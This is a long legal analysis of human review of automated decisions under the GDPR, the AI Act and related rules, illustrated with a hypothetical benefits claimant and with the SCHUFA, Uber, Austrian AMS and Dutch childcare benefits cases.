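Article 22 does not expressly require an organisation to hold back a decision while a reviewer examines it, but the Dutch regulator derives a similar requirement by interpretation. In a letter to the tax authority, it says that if no specific law covers automated risk selection, significant effects on the person may begin only after meaningful human intervention. It rejects the idea that profiling is acceptable as long as a person steps in after the decision. The AEPD likewise asks whether the procedure lets someone intervene before the organisation applies the decision to the individual.

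Under that approach, Ana's agency would have had to examine her payslips before 15 March or keep paying her until it did. The caseworker's signature on 20 April would come too late, however carefully they read the file. This protection is strong because it doesn't depend on Ana objecting or on a reviewer noticing her claim among hundreds.

The GDPR also gives individuals two ways to interrupt the use of their data, although neither fits a stopped payment well. Article 18 lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data restrict its processing while the organisation checks it. Article 21 lets a person object to processing based on a public task or a legitimate interest, and the organisation must then interrupt profiling unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

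Ana would struggle to use Article 18 because her payroll record is accurate. She could dispute the score, since the Working Party's guidelines extend the right of rectification to a profile or score as well as the data behind it. But the guidelines also say that a computer profile showing a patient at high risk of heart disease isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never falls ill, because it only states a probability. The agency could defend the figure of 82 in the same way, leaving Ana the right to add a statement about the late payday. Even a successful restriction would stop the agency from using her data without restarting her benefit, and it could delay the payment if the agency needs those data to calculate it.

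Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to giving overseers real power to stop a system. They must be able to intervene in a high-risk system or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is easy to picture for a factory machine, but for a benefits system someone has to decide what it is. If stopping the system leaves every flagged claim suspended, it protects the next claimant but not Ana. To protect her too, the agency would have to define the safe state as one in which payments continue, or combine the button with the overseer's power to disregard a single output.

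Article 26 also requires the organisation to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation makes that decision, so an overseer who finds the danger may not have the power to suspend use. Data protection regulators have a stronger power from outside the organisation, because Article 58 of the GDPR allows them to limit or ban processing temporarily. A regulator would be more likely to use that power against the matching rule than to protect one person's March rent.

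A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The app can recommend suspending a courier, but it can't lock the courier out until a human has decided to. Less harmful decisions can still take effect automatically, leaving the worker to seek a review later.

### Paying for the damage

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from an infringement of the regulation has a right to compensation. The organisation is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Ana's €310 in interest and fees would be material damage, and months of worry might count as non-material.

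Her difficulty would be proving an infringement. If the agency stopped her payment by machine with no law to authorise it, it broke Article 22 and her borrowing costs followed from that. But if a valid law with suitable safeguards authorised the system, and the agency misunderstood a double wage, she might argue that it breached the GDPR's duty to keep data accurate, though the payroll total was correct. If that failed, she would have to rely on national rules about the liability of public bodies, because the right to compensation covers only unlawful processing of data, which many wrong decisions don't involve.

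The AI Act contains no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover defective software but mainly compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data. They would not compensate Ana for the interest on a loan she took out for her rent. Under California's privacy law, consumers can sue only over certain data breaches. In the UK, people can claim compensation on much the same terms as under the GDPR.

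Only the Platform Work Directive connects compensation to the review itself. If a platform has infringed a worker's rights and can't rectify the decision, it must offer adequate compensation. A platform that locked a courier out of the app for ten days, for example, can restore the account but not the chance to make those deliveries. The rule could cover the lost earnings because rectifying the decision doesn't recover them, or exclude them because the platform has rectified the decision. If it excludes them, the courier should still be able to rely on the directive's general right to redress, which includes compensation for damage, but may have to bring a separate claim.

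In all these regimes, the organisation pays the compensation, usually after a court case or a formal claim. A reviewer may be sure that the agency owes Ana the €310 its mistake cost her, but none of the rules requires the agency to let that reviewer pay her.

### Reporting a fault to someone who can fix it

Article 22 gives a reviewer who discovers the late-payday problem in Ana's file no specific way to get the matching rule changed. Many organisations, including all public authorities except courts acting as courts, must have a data protection officer who advises on compliance and reports to the highest management level. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested that this officer could help oversee human intervention. But the officer can only advise, and the GDPR sets no deadline for answering a colleague who reports a fault.

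The Dutch draft says reviewers should know where to take concerns, and the organisation should be able to change both its process and its algorithm in response. For example, if reviewers notice that people with a certain level of education are flagged unusually often, someone should investigate for bias. The draft also warns organisations against making the reviewer responsible for the whole process. But it sets no time limit and doesn't specify who must receive concerns, so an organisation could satisfy much of it just by setting up an inbox for them.

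The AI Act has firmer duties, but they start only once the organisation or supplier has identified a possible problem. An organisation that suspects that a system endangers people's rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier or distributor and the public authority responsible for supervising the product. A supplier that finds its system doesn't comply with the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act leaves the organisation to arrange its own channel between the official with Ana's payslips and the manager who has to notify the supplier.

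The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If oversight reveals that a decision infringed someone's rights, or that the system creates a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by modifying the system or ceasing to use it. If Ana's agency had been under such a duty, it would have had to deal with the late-payday problem after finding that the decision infringed her rights. But the directive doesn't require a search for people whom the same fault has already harmed, such as the other employees at Ana's firm who never objected.

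### Who holds each power

The comparison below shows the gaps. "None" means that the provisions on automated decisions or oversight contain no specific duty, though other law might help.

| Rule | Pause | Reverse | Compensate | Escalate | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Organisation must interrupt some data use if a person disputes accuracy or objects | Reviewer needs authority if the review is to take a decision outside Article 22 | Organisation, if an infringement caused the damage | None for the reviewer | Since 25 May 2018 |
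| Dutch guidance and the 2025 letter | Organisation must hold back significant effects until review, in automated risk selection without a specific law | Reviewer, with enough time and no undue pressure | None | Organisation should give reviewers a route for concerns | Since July and August 2025, as interpretation of the GDPR |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseer can stop the system; organisation must suspend it if it may endanger people | Overseer can override or reverse an output | None | Organisation must inform the supplier and the authorities | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring |
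| Platform Work Directive | Human must decide on account restrictions, suspensions and terminations | Overseer can override; platform must rectify infringements | Platform, where it can't rectify | Platform must prevent repeated infringements | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK reform of 2025 | None specific to automated decisions | Organisation must offer human intervention and a way to contest | Organisation, if an infringement caused the damage | None for the reviewer | Since February 2026 |
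| California regulations | None for a decision under review | Reviewer needs authority if the technology is to fall outside the rules, or to hear appeals | None | None for the reviewer | From 1 January 2027 for automated decisions |

These texts give an individual the power to reverse a decision more often than any other power. Even on reversal, the GDPR guidelines and California's definition mainly set out how an organisation can avoid falling under stricter rules. Article 14 of the AI Act gives the overseer a more direct claim to the tools for oversight, and the Platform Work Directive also protects overseers from retaliation for using them.

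Organisations, rather than reviewers, are responsible for paying compensation and correcting faulty systems. That makes sense for large payments and software changes, but it leaves a reviewer dependent on managers for anything beyond the single decision. Outside platform work, no rule in the table requires an organisation to respond when a reviewer reports a fault, or to find everyone else the fault has affected. Nobody has a clear duty to keep paying a claimant during a review, except where the Dutch regulator's interpretation applies or national benefits law provides for it.

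Timing weakens the protection further. The AI Act contains the most detailed rules for public bodies, but they don't yet apply. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and workers aren't fully protected until they do. In a country that hasn't done so, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The courier might be able to claim damages from the state for the delay.

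### The dispute over Article 22

Regulators have been tightening what counts as human involvement, but the Commission's Digital Omnibus would make it easier to automate decisions without it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critique from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects, as EDRi does, that the proposal would move away from a general ban on such decisions. Supporters can answer that the three existing grounds for automation would remain, and that the current wording leaves businesses unsure when they may use them.

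Most of the practical change concerns contracts. At present, an organisation that justifies automating a decision as necessary for a contract has to consider less intrusive methods. Under the Working Party's guidelines, a firm with tens of thousands of job applications may need a machine to produce a shortlist, but automation isn't necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist. A small lender with forty applications a week could struggle to meet that test, since an employee could read them all. The Commission's proposal would remove that obstacle.

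Member states partly reversed the Commission's proposed changes. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". A later draft fits the first description better. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restores the language of a right, but its preamble keeps the Commission's point about contracts. An organisation would only have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. Because only automated methods are compared, the small lender would no longer have to explain why its employee couldn't read forty applications.

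The Council's mandate of 21 October came five months after that draft, and Cornelißen stresses that any line of it may change in the talks. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft in Parliament that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft from the civil liberties committee.

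The argument is mostly about when an organisation may make decisions without human involvement. Neither the Commission's proposal to relax the contract test nor the Council's return to the wording of a right would give reviewers more time, protect them from a manager's displeasure or give them a way to report a faulty rule. Ana's agency relies on legislation rather than a contract, so the dispute over the contract test would hardly affect her.

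## When courts have treated human review as real or nominal

When someone challenges an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR and is told that a person made it, the court has to decide whether that person's part was large enough to count. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first ruled on the article in December 2023, in a case where one company calculated a score and the staff of other companies used it.

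### A score that banks almost always follow

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores consumers on how likely they are to repay a loan. It assumes that each person will behave like others who share certain characteristics with them. In the dispute behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to say which factors went into the score or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only passed on information, and that the businesses receiving it made the decisions. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.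 That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU answered that it could, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. Whether it affected OQ significantly enough for Article 22 depended on how lenders used the score. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". If the recipient "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score counts as the decision.

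The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

The ruling gives little legal weight to a bank employee's formal authority. Suppose an employee sees 200 low-scoring applications in a year, may approve any of them, and approves four. The score has in practice settled nearly every application, so under the CJEU's reasoning the score is the decision, even though the bank can truthfully say that a person decided all 200.

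This test measures how much the score influences the decision, not how carefully the employee reviews the file. An employee who studied every file and agreed with 196 of the scores would produce the same figures as one who looked only at the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges took their account of lenders' behaviour from the Wiesbaden court. They didn't examine what any employee had read before refusing a loan. They also didn't set a percentage, so it is unclear how the test would apply to a bank that approved, say, a third of its low-scoring applicants.

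The ruling also splits the power to reverse the outcome between two organisations. If the score counts as the decision, SCHUFA owes OQ a human reviewer. That reviewer can correct her score, but the loan is still up to the bank employee, who can't change the score. OQ could win her argument with SCHUFA and still have to apply to the bank again.

The judgment is most useful to Ana on the safeguards that Article 22 leaves to national law. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee at least the minimum safeguards that already apply to decisions based on a contract or consent, including human intervention. Her parliament therefore can't authorise the system without providing for a human reviewer. The court also confirmed the regulators' view that Article 22 is a general ban.

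### An explanation good enough to argue with

A person who asks for a review needs grounds for challenging the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK wanted to know how the agency had reached its result, and after several rounds of proceedings a Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the agency had to tell her.

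The case concerned Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025 the court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can tell which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her the algorithm would not, because a formula is not an intelligible explanation.

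A credit scoring agency can have trade secrets. But CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the agency can't use them to withhold the information from a regulator or a court, which must weigh the agency's interest against the customer's. Under that rule, SCHUFA's blanket refusal to tell OQ the factors and weights it used would be hard to defend.

The right to contest a decision would be of little use without this. Suppose the benefits agency tells Ana only that her claim scored 82. She might send her tenancy agreement, a bank statement and a letter from her doctor, none of which bears on the mistake. If the agency tells her that February's payroll total was twice the usual figure, and that a single wage would have kept her score below 70, she knows to send her payslips and ask her employer for a letter about the late payday, so the official reviewing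 her objection has the relevant fact.

A reviewer may need the same explanation as the customer. A phone company employee who wanted to help CK could hardly have done so knowing only that she had failed a credit check. The CJEU's ruling entitles the customer to an explanation but doesn't require the credit agency to give it to the phone company's staff.

### Uber's two reviewers

The clearest court examination of actual reviewers comes from Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Drivers backed by a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), sued there after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the dispute was mostly about the word "solely" in Article 22.

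Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only detected possible fraud. Uber said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could deactivate an account only if two employees agreed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted this explanation in March 2021 and found that there had been meaningful human intervention.

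As described, that procedure protects a driver better than Ana's agency protects her. Either employee can keep the account open by disagreeing, while a single caseworker signs the letter that ends her benefit. But the court accepted a description of how the team was supposed to work without requiring Uber to show what two employees did with a particular driver's file.

The drivers who sued Ola, another ride-hailing company, had more success that month because Ola had no such team. It made some deductions from drivers' earnings automatically, and the court treated these as automated decisions. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge this was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decision-making under Article 22 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

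A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of six drivers. This does not clearly reverse the March ruling, because Uber had not appeared in court to defend itself. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the claims, which concerned alleged irregular trips and software for manipulating the driver app. The drivers said Uber had given them no further explanation and no appeal. The judgment gave the drivers the strongest remedy in this series of cases, but it is weak evidence about what Uber's risk team did, because nobody presented the team's side.

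One of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla, said that Uber had accused him of sharing his account after the app detected two sign-in attempts from different places. Transport for London then revoked his private hire licence, so he couldn't drive for Uber's competitors either (Computer Weekly, *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*). Uber could restore his account within a week, but it couldn't restore his licence or the fares he had missed.

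### What the appeal court asked to see

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers in the March 2021 case. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the risk team took the final step. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. Uber had told all four drivers that its decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts. Only the third driver's message said what the driver had allegedly done.

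The team worked in Kraków, Poland, and Uber said it had investigated each case manually. The judges found too little evidence for this. Uber hadn't explained how the employees had influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the first, second or fourth driver or given them a chance to respond. TaxiPoint reports that Uber also hadn't made clear what qualifications the employees had, and quotes the court's conclusion that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

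The judges also noticed that Uber had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to the driver before deciding whether to make a deactivation permanent. In such cases, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the software first warns the driver and temporarily blocks the account, and the risk team then contacts the driver. Even one such case would have shown that a driver's answer could reach someone who had not yet decided. WageIndicator's entry ends by giving the outcome as meaningful human intervention in all the cases, which contradicts its own account of the court's reasoning.

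The third driver lost on this point. Uber said that somebody had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute it. The court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is better evidence of real review than an organisation chart, because the interviewer might hear information that the software could not have had. If two people had signed in to Abdalla's account from different places because he had just changed phones, for example, he could have said so. But an interviewer may read out an accusation, note the denial and deactivate the account as planned. BDK Advokati does not mention any inquiry into whether the third driver's interviewer had the power to keep the account open, or had ever kept one open after an interview. A company following the case could therefore add a short telephone call to its procedure and change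 little else.

The two courts had heard much the same account of a two-person team, but they differed mainly in how much proof they required. A driver can't see the team's notes, its training records or the number of accounts it has cleared, so if a court accepts the company's description, the driver has no practical way to rebut it. The appeal court held it against Uber that it had produced so little evidence. That fits a principle the CJEU repeats in its SCHUFA judgment, that an organisation using personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR.

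The finding also gave the drivers a right to information. Uber had argued that details of its fraud checks would help cheats and competitors, but the judges held that this didn't justify withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had failed to comply and owed €584,000 in penalties. In ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, the drivers' lawyer complained that Uber had so far refused to carry out the order. More than two and a half years after the first ruling, the drivers were still trying to find out what they were accused of.

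### Real review can cost the person an explanation

The same appeal court decided two other cases that day, about how Uber and Ola allocated rides, set prices and scored drivers for their probability of fraud. No risk team was involved in these decisions by the companies. The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reported that the companies had two months to comply. In 2021 the district court had considered the effect of Uber's ride matching too slight to count as significant.

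*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three appeals, reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they took into account and the weight of each at an aggregate level. A general description of their systems was not enough. In Ola's case, the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The CJEU adopted a similar standard for credit agencies two years later.

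The Amsterdam appeal court limited the right to an explanation under Article 15 to solely automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the article's wording also allows a broader reading, which Austria's data protection authority had adopted in 2020, and gives the example of a person who takes the final decision after an algorithm has played a crucial supporting part. On the Amsterdam court's reading, someone affected by such a decision has no right under Article 15 to an explanation of the algorithm.

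Showing that human review is real can deprive people of an explanation that would help them use it. If Ana's agency convinces a court that its official really does consider each objection, it has shown that the decision isn't solely automated, so it no longer owes her an explanation of the score under Article 15. She then has to guess what the official needs to see. The third Uber driver was in a comparable position, since the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused that driver's request. The AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated, but the Act may not cover Ana's case.

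### Training and instructions in Austria

The Amsterdam judges could ask about past cases, but a court has much less evidence when an agency is still about to introduce a system. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort jobseekers into three groups using a computer's estimate of their chances of finding work. A person's group would affect the kind of support they received, though counsellors would make the final decision. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from the start of 2021.

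The dispute was about how counsellors would behave. The AMS pointed to its instructions and training against adopting the estimate unquestioningly, while the regulator feared that counsellors would come to adopt it routinely. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020 and accepted that the counsellors made the decision. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It held that the estimate could itself be the automated decision if it largely determined a jobseeker's group, even when a counsellor had the last word. The lower court had to reconsider the case and establish how much the estimate influenced the outcome.

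This matters to Ana because it applies the reasoning in SCHUFA within a single organisation. In SCHUFA, the CJEU was worried that a credit agency and a bank would each say the other was responsible. The AMS, like Ana's benefits agency, both ran the system and employed the people who were supposed to check it. It could have explained the estimate to jobseekers itself, so the gap in protection was smaller, but the Austrian court still asked who or what really determined the result.

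Training materials and instructions are reasonable evidence of what managers intended, but they are little evidence of how a counsellor acts with a full waiting room and a duty to justify every departure from the computer's estimate. A court could learn more if the agency had run a test that recorded which group each counsellor chose before and after seeing the estimate. If nearly all the changes went towards the estimate, the instruction to question it would have had little effect.

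### A fine for acting before anyone looks

The 2023 appeal concerned whether two employees had done enough before Uber permanently closed an account. A later case concerned the temporary block that came before closure. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-highest fine under the GDPR, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of 171 drivers (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million*).

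CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, which worked with its Dutch counterpart, identifies the unlawful steps. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud, and deactivated them temporarily or permanently when customers' ratings were too low. The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which left drivers unable to earn money through the app.

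*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Toby Sterling of Reuters, reports that Uber has stopped the practice but says its policies include human review and that it will appeal. Both sides could be right about whether humans were involved, because a risk team may examine a suspected fraud thoroughly after the software has locked the driver out. The regulator objects that nobody reviewed the cases before drivers were locked out. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had lost their income through Uber from one moment to the next.

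The authority therefore treated a temporary measure as a decision in its own right. If the courts agree, a careful review afterwards won't make an automatic suspension lawful. The regulator took the same position in its 2025 letter to the Dutch tax authority. For Ana, this again means that a signature in April can't justify stopping her payment in March.

This case comes closer than the others to requiring a power to pause, but the authority ruled on Uber's conduct and didn't specify what its reviewers must be able to do. Uber could comply by having an employee approve each suspension before it takes effect, or by leaving the account open while the risk team investigates. The first option would do little to protect drivers if the employee had thirty seconds to approve each suspension.

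The size of the fine gives companies a reason to take the question seriously. Ravia and Hammer put Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion, so the fine was roughly 1.9 per cent of it, just under half the legal maximum. But drivers who lost fares would have to bring separate claims to recover them.

In a collective action that began in the Netherlands in 2026, WIE International argues on behalf of drivers in seven countries that Uber also breaches Article 22 when it sets drivers' pay and assigns rides without human involvement. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions or change how the system works. Because nobody could sensibly review each ride offer before a driver sees it, human review would probably come later, when a driver disputed the pay for a trip or a pattern of poor offers.

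### Questions the judges didn't need to answer

Under Article 22, judges decide whether or not a decision was solely automated, so they can stop once they find a serious enough defect in the human review. The Amsterdam appeal court had seen no sign of contact with three of the drivers and no adequate account of what the risk team contributed. It therefore did not need to determine how long an employee spent on each file, or whether the two employees worked independently or the second usually copied the first.

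The EU guidelines require a reviewer to have both authority and competence. The appeal court touched on competence when it remarked on the missing information about qualifications. It tested authority only indirectly, through the lack of evidence that a conversation with a driver had ever affected a decision. This is sensible because a protocol may give employees authority they never use. But examples alone can mislead. If Uber had produced five drivers whose accounts the team had kept open, the court would still not have known how many other innocent drivers the team had missed.

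These judges also did not ask whether managers in Kraków set targets that penalised employees for clearing accounts. Someone would have had to submit evidence of such targets, which a deactivated driver is unlikely to have. A former employee might have it, and a regulator that can demand internal documents might obtain it.

In such cases, judges treat compensation as something the company may owe the driver, and they had no reason to consider whether a reviewer should be able to pay it. They did not address escalation either. A court deciding Abdalla's claim can order Uber to restore his account without asking whether anyone on the risk team could get the sign-in rule changed, or whether anyone then looked for other drivers the rule had wrongly caught.

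### The cases that never reach a court

People have little reason to sue when a review goes their way, as when the risk team cleared a driver after a day or a bank employee ignored a low score and granted a loan. The case law therefore includes few successful reviews, and few of the mistakes in a person's favour that Binns had in mind. The drivers' victory in Amsterdam is good evidence that Uber failed to prove real review in three cases, but it provides little evidence of how often the team in Kraków corrected the software and none about reviewers at other companies.

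Many failed reviews also never reach a judgment. A person must first suspect that a computer was involved, then find the money and patience to pursue the claim. The Uber drivers had a union and a data rights organisation behind them, and the French drivers had a human rights group. CK took a dispute over a €10 phone contract to the EU's highest court, which few customers would do. Benefit claimants who owe rent are even less likely to start a case that may take years, and some companies will settle a strong claim before a judge rules.

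Good records can also matter as much as good review. The March 2021 ruling suggests that a careless team with well-written protocols might fare better in court than a conscientious team that kept no notes. The system may also have changed by the time a judgment arrives. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's answer, while the Dutch authority's fine in 2026 was for conduct that had ended in 2022.

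## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which ran the childcare benefit, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back money that most had long since spent on childcare. Some families lost their homes, and some marriages broke down. Few people take an automated decision to court, but many of these parents did, and for years they lost. The affair became widely known in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The families had access to human review: officials checked claims by hand, parents could object, and judges heard appeals.

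### How the benefit worked

The Netherlands introduced the benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study and send their children to registered childcare. The state covers part of the cost and the parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), puts the state's share at up to 96 per cent for low-income households and 33.3 per cent for high-income households.

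The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so parents can owe money without doing anything wrong, for example because one of them got a pay rise in the autumn. In *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service criticised lawmakers for making individuals responsible for the accuracy of the information used to calculate their benefits when mistakes were likely and repayments could be high. Low-income households faced the largest repayments because they had received the most.

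### What the model selected and what the official saw

From 2013 to 2020, the tax authority used a *risk classification model* to find applications and renewals that were likely to contain errors. The model was built by comparing past applications the authority had judged correct with others it had judged incorrect. It assigned points for several dozen risk factors and added them up to give each application a risk score. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it could adjust itself without a programmer writing each change.

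An application can be incorrect because a parent lied or because a parent forgot a signature. A model trained on both kinds of incorrect application may give a family a high score only because it resembles people who struggle with forms. Low-scoring applications skipped the manual check, so officials had little chance of discovering how many errors they contained.

One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because a factor that separates Dutch citizens from everyone else sorts people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. The Dutch data protection regulator had already concluded in July 2020 that the authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

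According to Amnesty International, the official who reviewed a file flagged by the model got no information about the reasons for the score, but could label the applicant a fraudster over even a minor error. An official who doesn't know why a file is suspicious has to search all of it for a fault. There is a good chance of finding one, because a childcare file holds contracts, invoices, records of hours and proof of payment.

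### The payment stops

Suppose a low-income couple has childcare costs of €20,000 a year. The state covers 96 per cent, which is €19,200 a year or €1,600 a month. The couple must pay the other €800 but can pay only €600 because their car breaks down. The tax authority did apply the rules that follow.

When the model selects the couple's renewal, the payments stop. Amnesty International says that selection immediately suspended payments, before the official had examined anything. The couple must now find €1,600 a month or take their child out of childcare, in which case one of them may have to give up work. Like Ana's agency, the tax authority withheld the family's money when it could have delayed the harmful decision and kept paying while an official telephoned the childcare provider.

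The official then asks the couple for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer, and the authority consistently refused to explain its decisions, so the couple might send payslips and a tenancy agreement when the official is looking for proof of a €200 payment.

The authority also had a financial reason not to clear people, because it had to show that the money it recovered covered the cost of its new fraud detection methods. The committee of inquiry found that such business cases encouraged organisations to look for more fraud, even where none existed. An official who restored the couple's €1,600 a month would have added nothing to the amount recovered, whereas one who found a fault in their file could have added €19,200.

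### All of the money back

A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete personal contribution, was enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefit already paid and stop future payments. For example, a couple might receive €19,200, which is 96 per cent of €20,000 in childcare costs, but have proof of only €19,800 of those costs. A proportionate calculation would entitle them to 96 per cent of €19,800, or €19,008, so they would owe €192. Under the authority's rule, they would owe the full €19,200, a hundred times as much. A high-income family with the same costs and the same mistake would owe €6,660.

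The authority then stopped some parents from repaying the debt in instalments. If it had labelled parents as fraudsters, and they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against them by default, without verifying it. That record disqualified them from payment plans. Amnesty International says the authority used the €3,000 threshold solely to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

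The authority used a fixed threshold to decide what the couple had intended, which required no machine learning, and nobody examined their intent. A reviewer with the power to reverse the decision could have removed the label and allowed a payment plan, although at €100 a month the couple would have needed sixteen years to clear the debt. To cancel most of the debt, someone would have had to depart from the authority's reading of the law, and the fraud policy left officials little or no room to consider a family's circumstances.

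### Objections and appeals

The couple could object to the decision, but under Dutch administrative law an objection does not normally suspend the decision it challenges, so they went without the benefit while they waited for an answer. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefit the authority had stopped, and called the approach disproportionately harsh. The authority had left their objections unanswered far beyond the legal time limits. Even an official with full authority to reverse such a decision could have done little for parents who had already lost a job because they had no childcare.

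Parents who lost their objection could go to court and finally to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. It was independent and could annul the authority's decision. But until October 2019, it interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't show they had paid their whole contribution had no right to any benefit for that year, and that the authority had to recover everything it had paid. Under that interpretation, the couple lost their entire benefit because of a €200 shortfall, and the judges believed they could not consider how a €19,200 debt would affect them.

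On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position. It ruled that the authority could grant benefit for the costs parents had actually paid, and that it had to weigh the consequences for the family before recovering money. Parliament had not changed the rules in the meantime, so if the 2019 reading was right, the judges could have helped earlier families too. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

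The committee of inquiry was more critical and concluded that the administrative courts knew of the devastating results and ignored them. It recommended moving the Administrative Jurisdiction Division out of the Council of State, which also advises the government on legislation, and into the ordinary judiciary. That might make the judges more independent, but it would not by itself have changed their interpretation, since independent judges can also read a harsh law strictly.

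### The warning of March 2017

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the authority's benefits department, wrote a memo about the group of families that the Ombudsman was investigating. She concluded that the authority had treated them wrongly and advised it to compensate them. Managers set her advice aside, and parliament didn't learn of the memo until 2020.

Palmen was better placed than the official with the flagged file. She understood the law, had looked at a whole group of cases and had put her conclusion in writing to people who could act on it, but they did not have to respond. If managers had been required to accept her advice or tell parliament why they rejected it, they might have stopped full recovery more than two years before the court did. Compensating a few hundred families in 2017 would also have been much cheaper than compensating tens of thousands later.

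According to Amnesty International, four public advisory bodies, including the Court of Audit and the Ombudsman, also warned the government in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Like Palmen, they could give advice but couldn't make anyone follow it.

### The blacklist

The tax authority also kept a list of people it suspected of fraud, called the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV). It held the names of about 270,000 people when the authority switched it off in February 2020. Many didn't know they were on it, and they could be refused a payment plan or help with their debts because of it.

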